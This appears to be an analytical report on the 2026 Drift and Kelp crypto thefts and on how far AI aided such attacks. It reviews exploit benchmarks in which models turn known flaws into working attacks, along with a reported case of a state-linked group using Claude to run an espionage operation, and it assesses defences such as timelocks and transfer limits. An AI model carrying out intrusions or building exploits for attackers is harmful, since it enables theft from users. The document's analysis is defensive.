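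DefiIgnas, an independent analyst whom yyctrader cites, thought the attackers behind April's smaller thefts were probably using AI to look for protocols that held at least $100,000, rarely received updates and shared flaws with previously hacked projects. The Sweat contract fits this description, as its main DeFi feature had gone seven months without an update. But this is weak evidence that AI chose it, because plenty of contracts go that long without an update and human thieves also prefer neglected targets.

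Figures for the first half of 2026 show a much bigger increase, but it is harder to trust. Blockaid verified 212 exploits in those six months, about 3.4 times as many as it recorded in all of 2025, according to Unchained (2026). That implies only about 62 for 2025, which is lower than the other counts. Immunefi, a bug bounty platform, counted 97 attacks that year, according to Coinlive, and the security firm SlowMist counted 121 in the first half of 2025 alone, according to crypto.news.

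SlowMist found about twice as many incidents in half of 2025 as Blockaid found in the whole year. Blockaid probably missed many small thefts in 2025, or left them out under its rules. If it has since started watching more blockchains or counting smaller thefts, some of its increase comes from better detection. Comparing Blockaid's 212 with SlowMist's 121 would suggest a rise of about 75%, but that comparison is also unreliable because the two companies use different rules.

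Four incidents, at Kelp, Drift, Resolv and CowSwap, accounted for about $707 million of the half-year's losses. The other 208 were much smaller, totaling roughly $358 million and averaging $1.7 million each. Blockaid expects more AI-related exploits in the coming months, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

Chainalysis has looked at unverified contracts, where AI could make an especially large difference. Most projects publish their contracts' source code so that anyone can verify that it matches the program on the blockchain. When a project doesn't, an attacker has to reconstruct the logic from machine code, which is slow and tedious for a person. Over six months, attackers stole about $36.7 million from unverified contracts, compared with more than $1 billion from verified ones, according to MEXC's *Unverified Smart Contracts Increasingly Targeted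 In $36.7M Wave Of Crypto Exploits*. If the larger figure includes Drift and Kelp, more than half of it came from thefts that had nothing to do with reading code. One six-month total also can't show whether attacks on unverified contracts are becoming more common.

The largest of these cases seems to be Truebit, which lost $26 million in January. Twelve days earlier, the thief's address had taken 5 ether from a project called Sparkle. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* quotes Chainalysis's conclusion that the thief was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" and working up from small targets to large ones.

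An AI scanner would work like this, but so would a patient programmer. Truebit was also one of the 12 contracts in Cheng and colleagues' test, where only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited it. Neither was on sale in January. Another company's model might have managed it, or the thief may have used a weaker model for part of the work, but the thief probably didn't get the exploit simply by asking a chatbot for it.

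The best-known suspected use of AI against contract code was in November 2025, when an attacker stole more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer by exploiting the direction in which its contracts rounded numbers. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Halborn of signs that the attacker had used an AI assistant. If Halborn is right, AI had already contributed to a theft of the kind these tests measure five months before the Kelp theft.

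AI scanning therefore probably explains part of the rise in small exploits. The timing and the economics support this, but nobody appears to have published how many of April's attackers used AI.

### Evidence on deception and intrusion

Drift's attackers deceived people into signing and Kelp's broke into servers, and tests of contract code don't measure either skill. Huang and colleagues note that their collection also lacks attacks that take several transactions, such as manipulating a protocol's governance, which is close to what happened at Drift.

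The most relevant real case is the misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Bankless, a Chinese state-linked group used the model to run most of an espionage operation with little human input. Bloomberg reports that a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The operation took place at least five months before the Kelp theft. Kelp's attackers spent more than two weeks exploring LayerZero's cloud systems, and an AI agent could plausibly have helped with that.

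Models have also improved quickly on tests of ordinary hacking skills. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, into working attacks. In May, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model that Anthropic ran did so in any. In ExploitGym, a broader test with 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within two hours and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to become widely available in six to twelve months, but it took about four. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench for a model that the company began releasing to customers in September.

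But the April attackers do not seem to have needed such skills. They entered LayerZero's cloud systems with a developer's logins, and the flaw they may have used at Drift was already public.

The evidence on AI's role in deception is weaker. CertiK found that phishing in the first half of 2026 shifted from mass campaigns to carefully targeted attacks on people who control large sums, and that four incidents caused about 85% of the losses. AI may have contributed to this shift, since it can research a target and write convincing messages, but four incidents are too few to establish a trend.

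## How the industry responded, and what would have stopped each theft

Fairly ordinary precautions would probably have stopped both thefts. A waiting period on administrative changes would have given Drift's team time to block the takeover. A second verifier, or a check on how much rsETH existed on Unichain, would have blocked the message that emptied Kelp's bridge. Much of the public discussion in May was about AI instead, and some experts doubted that defence could work at all.

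### What the experts said

Niv Yehezkel, who runs security engineering at Chainalysis, told Bloomberg that elite hackers may once have been few, but that now "almost anyone is just a subscription away from operating like an elite hacker". Aneirin Flynn, chief executive of the audit firm Failsafe, said the cost of finding flaws was "trending to zero". Flynn said hackers who used to need months to find a weakness in a protocol now need days or even hours.

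The tests of AI agents broadly support both men on flaws in code, though neither Drift nor Kelp lost its money through one.

Yuan Han Li, a partner at the investment firm Blockchain Capital, wants more circuit breakers, which pause or slow transactions above a set size. Circuit breakers limit how much a thief can take before somebody responds, but they do not keep the thief out.

TRM's Nick Carlsen thinks defence alone is bound to fail against North Korean hackers who use AI. He said "They need to be hacked," and proposes using their own methods against them to take the money back.

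### The objections to hacking back

Carlsen did not say who should do the hacking, and its legality depends heavily on who does it. An American company that broke into the thieves' computers would risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer without authorization. A government agency might avoid that risk because the act exempts lawful work by police and intelligence agencies. It does not exempt victims acting alone, and bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 to give some of them a limited defence did not pass.

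A counterattack could also hit the wrong machine. According to LayerZero, the Kelp attackers reached its systems through commercial VPN services, so anyone striking back at the apparent source would have hit a VPN company. Even breaking into the thieves' own machine may not recover the ether, because moving it requires its private key, which the thieves can keep on a device that never goes online.

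A government agency would have had three months to act while Drift's attackers left their ether alone, but less time after the Kelp theft, because those attackers converted most of their ether into bitcoin within two weeks.

No financial regulator appears to have publicly backed or rejected Carlsen's proposal. Arbitrum's seizure of the Kelp attackers' ether was the closest successful action, but the council used its power over its own network and did not break into anyone's computer.

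Carlsen is right that a state can keep trying until a defender makes a mistake. But neither target was well defended, so these two thefts are poor evidence that defence is hopeless.

### Seven defences against two thefts

| Defence | Drift | Kelp |
|---|---|---|
| Timelock on administrative changes | Very probably, if somebody was watching | No: the attackers changed no settings |
| Independent check of what signers approve | Probably | No: nobody at Kelp signed anything |
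| Minimum liquidity for oracle prices | Only if the administrator could not switch it off | No |
| Several verifiers with separate data sources | Not relevant | Very probably |
| Check against the source chain's supply | Not relevant | Yes, for this message |
| Withdrawal limits | Only if raising them took time | Would have cut the loss by more than 90% |
| Caps on collateral | Only if raising them took time | No, but Aave would have lost far less |

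TRM Labs drew three lessons from the Drift theft: keep timelocks, test prices before accepting a token as collateral, and have signers verify the full content of what they sign. The timelock, which delays an administrator's changes, matters most because the attackers already controlled the exchange by the time they dealt with prices and limits.

If Drift had copied the 12-hour wait used by the lender Kamino, the attackers would have become administrators at about 04:05 UTC on 2 April, because they submitted their two approvals shortly after 16:05 UTC on 1 April. The other three council members would have had those 12 hours to stop them. They would also have needed an alert, because a queued change of administrator moves no money and is easy to overlook.

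Timelocks also delay legitimate fixes. A sensible compromise is to delay only changes that loosen the rules, so a team can still pause a contract or lower a limit immediately.

Independent checks on signatures might have stopped the Drift theft earlier. A separate computer could have translated each request into plain language and shown signers that they were handing over the exchange. The check takes time, and it fails if signers trust the person asking and skip it. For Kelp, the equivalent would have been a verifier that compared several sources before signing. According to OpenZeppelin, the Security Alliance advises querying several independent servers and treating any disagreement as a possible attack.

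TRM's advice on prices is only partly convincing. It recommends minimum liquidity and time-weighted prices, which average a token's price over a period. A liquidity rule would have excluded CarbonVote, whose market held perhaps $500, but a strict one would also exclude small, legitimate tokens. Time-weighted prices would not have helped, because the attackers had kept CarbonVote near $1 for three weeks. An administrator who can choose the price feed can also ignore either test, unless the program enforces it or a timelock protects it.

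A simple check on supply would have stopped the Kelp theft. The bridge contract on Ethereum could have kept its own tally for each blockchain, adding tokens as they left for that chain and subtracting them as they returned. False data from the verifier's servers could not have changed this tally. Unichain's tally would have stood at about 49 rsETH, so the contract would have rejected a message reporting the return of 116,500.

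This works reliably only if every transfer passes through Ethereum. If holders can send rsETH straight from Arbitrum to Unichain, Ethereum's tally for Unichain will be too low, and the contract may reject legitimate withdrawals. The attackers could also have forged a message from a chain with more rsETH on it, if they could also feed the verifier false data about that chain. A second verifier protects every route, but only if it is independent of the first.

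### A limit of 5,000 rsETH an hour

Kelp paused its contracts 46 minutes after the theft. If its bridge had released at most 5,000 rsETH an hour, the single message for 116,500 rsETH would have failed. But anyone can read such a limit on the blockchain, so the attackers would presumably have forged smaller messages. The amount they could have taken before the pause would depend on how the contract measured an hour.

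With a rolling window, the contract looks back over the previous 60 minutes. The attackers could have taken 5,000 rsETH at 17:35 and nothing more before the pause at 18:21. If the allowance instead refills steadily and starts full, they could have taken

$$5{,}000 + 5{,}000 \times \frac{46}{60} \approx 8{,}833.$$

If the count resets on the hour, they could have taken 5,000 before 18:00 and another 5,000 just after it.

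| How the limit counts | rsETH lost before the pause | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling 60 minutes | 5,000 | $12.5 million |
| Steady refill | 8,833 | $22 million |
| Reset on the hour | 10,000 | $25 million |
| No limit (the actual theft) | 116,500 | $292 million |

Kelp might have taken longer to notice a smaller theft. But under a rolling limit, the attackers would still have needed about 23 hours to take the full amount, and they would have had to keep flooding LayerZero's outside data sources throughout.

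The limit of 5,000 is generous, because the largest genuine transfer from Unichain to Ethereum by late August was 1,000 rsETH. A rolling limit of 1,000 rsETH an hour would have reduced the loss to about $2.5 million. No single genuine transfer would have exceeded that limit, but several large ones in the same hour would have had to wait.

The bridge would need an overall limit as well as a limit on each route. Ethereum was one of 16 blockchains with rsETH, so with only the route limits, an attacker who could falsify messages from all 15 others could take 75,000 rsETH from Ethereum in the first hour.

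Ethena, which issues the dollar token USDe, already had a similar limit. According to BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits* (2026), it caps transfers between blockchains at $10 million per chain per hour, even if an attacker fully controls a verifier. Guy Young, who works on Ethena, said this would have "prevented Kelp". The limit would have prevented most of the loss, since $10 million an hour is about 4,000 rsETH, but it would not have stopped the forgery.

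Drift had withdrawal limits, but the attackers raised them. If they had been unable to, the USDC limit (apparently $25 million) would have kept about $46 million of the stolen USDC in the vault, at least until the limit reset.

### Limits on collateral

A cap on collateral would have made the stolen rsETH much harder to turn into ether, though it would not have protected Kelp's bridge. Keone Hon, co-founder of the blockchain Monad, proposed caps that sit just above current use and rise to their full level over several hours.

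If Aave's customers on Ethereum had already pledged 400,000 rsETH and the cap allowed 1% more, the attackers could at first have pledged only 4,000 rsETH there, instead of the 53,000 they used for their largest loan. Hon estimated that such caps would have saved depositors $200 million. That is slightly more than the attackers borrowed from Aave, so the estimate assumes that the caps would have stopped nearly all of the borrowing. They might well have, although other lenders would have needed caps too. With the caps, an honest customer with a large deposit would have to wait or add it in pieces.

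Hon pointed to the theft from Resolv in March, in which the attacker could create unlimited tokens but got away with only $24 million because there were few places to sell them or borrow against them. Deliberate limits on lending seem to have worked at the lender Abracadabra, where hackers exploited six old contracts in October 2025 and took $1.8 million in its dollar token, MIM, of which 43 million were in circulation. Sigma Prime, a security firm, credits the limits with saving the company from ruin, and Abracadabra covered the loss from its treasury. But this is one small case, and the stolen amount alone does not show how much the hackers would have taken without the limits.

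### How a circuit breaker can do harm

The threshold is hard to set. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* describes an earlier proposal for a standard circuit breaker, based on the finding that protocols rarely lose more than 25% of their funds suddenly unless someone is robbing them. A 25% threshold would avoid most false alarms. But Kelp's bridge held 116,723 rsETH, so a thief could have taken about 29,000, worth $73 million, without tripping the breaker.

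Klas (2026) points out in *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect* that a circuit breaker with a threshold tight enough to stop a thief can also stop a liquidator. If liquidators cannot remove collateral while prices are falling, loans they would have closed in time go bad, so the circuit breaker causes the bad debt it was supposed to prevent.

Most of the money that left Aave during the run belonged to the depositors who withdrew it. A circuit breaker that counted every withdrawal would have trapped their money, as Compound's pause trapped its customers' money. Klas would therefore cap the protocol's losses, but not customers' withdrawals of their own funds. Losses are difficult to tell apart from legitimate withdrawals, however, and on Aave the attackers' loans looked like ordinary loans.

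Klas also proposes a way to make delays easier on customers. A customer who hits the limit could still close a position in full, avoiding the risk of liquidation, but would receive part of the cash later through a claim held in escrow. If the team discovered a theft in the meantime, it could cancel the thief's claims. Klas would also add a program that recalculates the protocol's books every few moments and pauses the protocol if they don't balance. The program's key could only be used to pause the protocol.

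Even so, a patient thief could stay below the limit and look like an ordinary customer. Anyone with enough capital can also trip the breaker on purpose and delay everyone else's withdrawals, as Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* warns. An administrator then has to step in.

That gives administrators more power, which attackers could misuse if they became administrators, as they did in one of the thefts. Aave limits this risk by keeping each power narrow. *Governance Framework v2* (TokenLogic, 2026) describes an Aave contract that can immediately freeze new deposits and loans in a market, but only a vote of token holders can unfreeze it. Existing customers can still repay and withdraw during a freeze. A thief who took control of this contract could cause serious disruption but could not take deposits.

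Other powers carry more risk. Aave's risk managers can double a cap on deposits or loans, then must wait 72 hours before changing it again. A pending change would cut that wait to 36 hours. They could then raise a cap eightfold in three days by doubling it three times, which would give people time to notice only if they were watching.

### Aave's new rules on collateral

Aave's legal chief, Linda Jeng, promised in early May that Aave would add cybersecurity to its collateral reviews and publish minimum standards, according to Bankless' *Aave to Tighten Collateral Standards Following Near Disaster KelpDAO Crisis* (2026). By the time Aave published its post-mortem on 31 May, its risk managers had made about 295 changes to its settings. TokenPost reports that 168 of these lowered caps on deposits and 66 lowered caps on loans.

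Some members wanted Aave to go further. In *Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*, Greenfield (2026) called the episode an Aave listing problem, not a Kelp or LayerZero problem. Greenfield counted four layers of wrapping in the rsETH on Layer 2s, yet customers could borrow 93% of its value. He proposed lower borrowing limits and a ban on tokens with too many layers.

The rules that Aave adopted concentrate more on how each token works. LlamaRisk (2026), in *Aave Risk Framework*, proposed them in June, and by late July TokenLogic described them as adopted. The main requirements for a token that crosses blockchains are:

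- at least three independent verifiers, with a company's whole network of servers counting as one
- a timelock of more than an hour on changes to the bridge, except emergency pauses and cuts to limits
- a transfer limit on each route, based on the highest flow that people have sustained there
- separate ways for the token's issuer and the bridge's operators to stop transfers
- a statement, in advance, of which holders bear the loss if someone robs the bridge

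The last rule responds to April's argument over whether all rsETH holders should share the loss. Aave's advisers can now veto a listing that fails a mandatory requirement, whereas before they could only recommend against it.

Kelp's bridge would have failed Aave's criteria badly. It had one verifier, no transfer limit, and a single ordinary key controlling its settings, which is the weakest level of control on Aave's scale. Drift's council would have ranked only one level higher, because it required only two of its five signers, less than a majority.

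But the rules on verifiers and transfer limits have a gap, because they apply only to routes "carrying Aave exposure". The forged message came from Unichain, which held almost no rsETH. If Aave does not lend against a token on some chain, an issuer could argue that the rules exclude the route from that chain, even though it can release the tokens that back everyone else's. LlamaRisk would probably reject that argument, since it says elsewhere that a token's risk includes every chain it exists on, but the rule should explicitly cover such routes.

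The framework also calls for an automatic freeze when the tokens locked in a bridge no longer match the claims on it. At Kelp, that mismatch appeared the moment the bridge paid out. Aave's staff took 77 minutes to freeze rsETH, and by then the attackers had finished borrowing. An automatic freeze within a minute or two could have prevented most of the loans. LlamaRisk had proposed a similar freeze for Ethena's token six months before the theft, in *Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025). It is unclear whether Aave had the system running for bridged tokens by December.

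Greenfield, whose company works on digital compliance records, objected in the forum thread that many of the required disclosures will arrive as PDF files, which an automatic freeze cannot easily use. He wants issuers to publish signed data that a program can read directly.

Some evidence suggests that Aave enforces the rules. In August it considered listing PAXG, a gold-backed token issued by Paxos. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* for August (2026) reports that it supported the listing only if Paxos put timelocks on upgrades, which Paxos confirmed. Transfer limits were further behind. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* for July (2026) reports that it was still working with bridge companies and issuers on a standard way to set them. No comparable theft appears to have tested the new rules yet.

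### Jupiter's limits, device monitoring and AI auditing

Siong Ong, co-founder of the Solana exchange Jupiter, told Bloomberg that the exchange already had something similar to Li's circuit breakers in May and was extending it. The article does not give the thresholds or any results.

Several of Failsafe's clients were installing software that watches laptops and phones for suspicious activity. This is meant to stop the kind of break-in that happened at LayerZero, and perhaps at Drift. But LayerZero already had such software on the developer's Mac, and it missed the malware. LayerZero has since made its software more aggressive. Limiting what one infected laptop can reach is probably a better investment.

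AI-assisted auditing began before the thefts. Zellic (2025), a security firm, introduced an automatic auditor called V12 in September 2025 and said it could detect bugs that earlier audits had missed and that had led to real thefts. Zellic chose these examples itself, so Dedaub's later test, in which a typical AI agent found 45% of known serious bugs, is more informative.

V12 audits Solidity code, so it could not have checked Drift's contracts, which are written in another language. It would have found nothing wrong with the code that paid out Kelp's rsETH. An AI tool that also checked settings could have flagged Kelp's single verifier. OpenZeppelin sells continuous reviews of such settings, partly using AI, but gives no figures on how often they catch a dangerous one.
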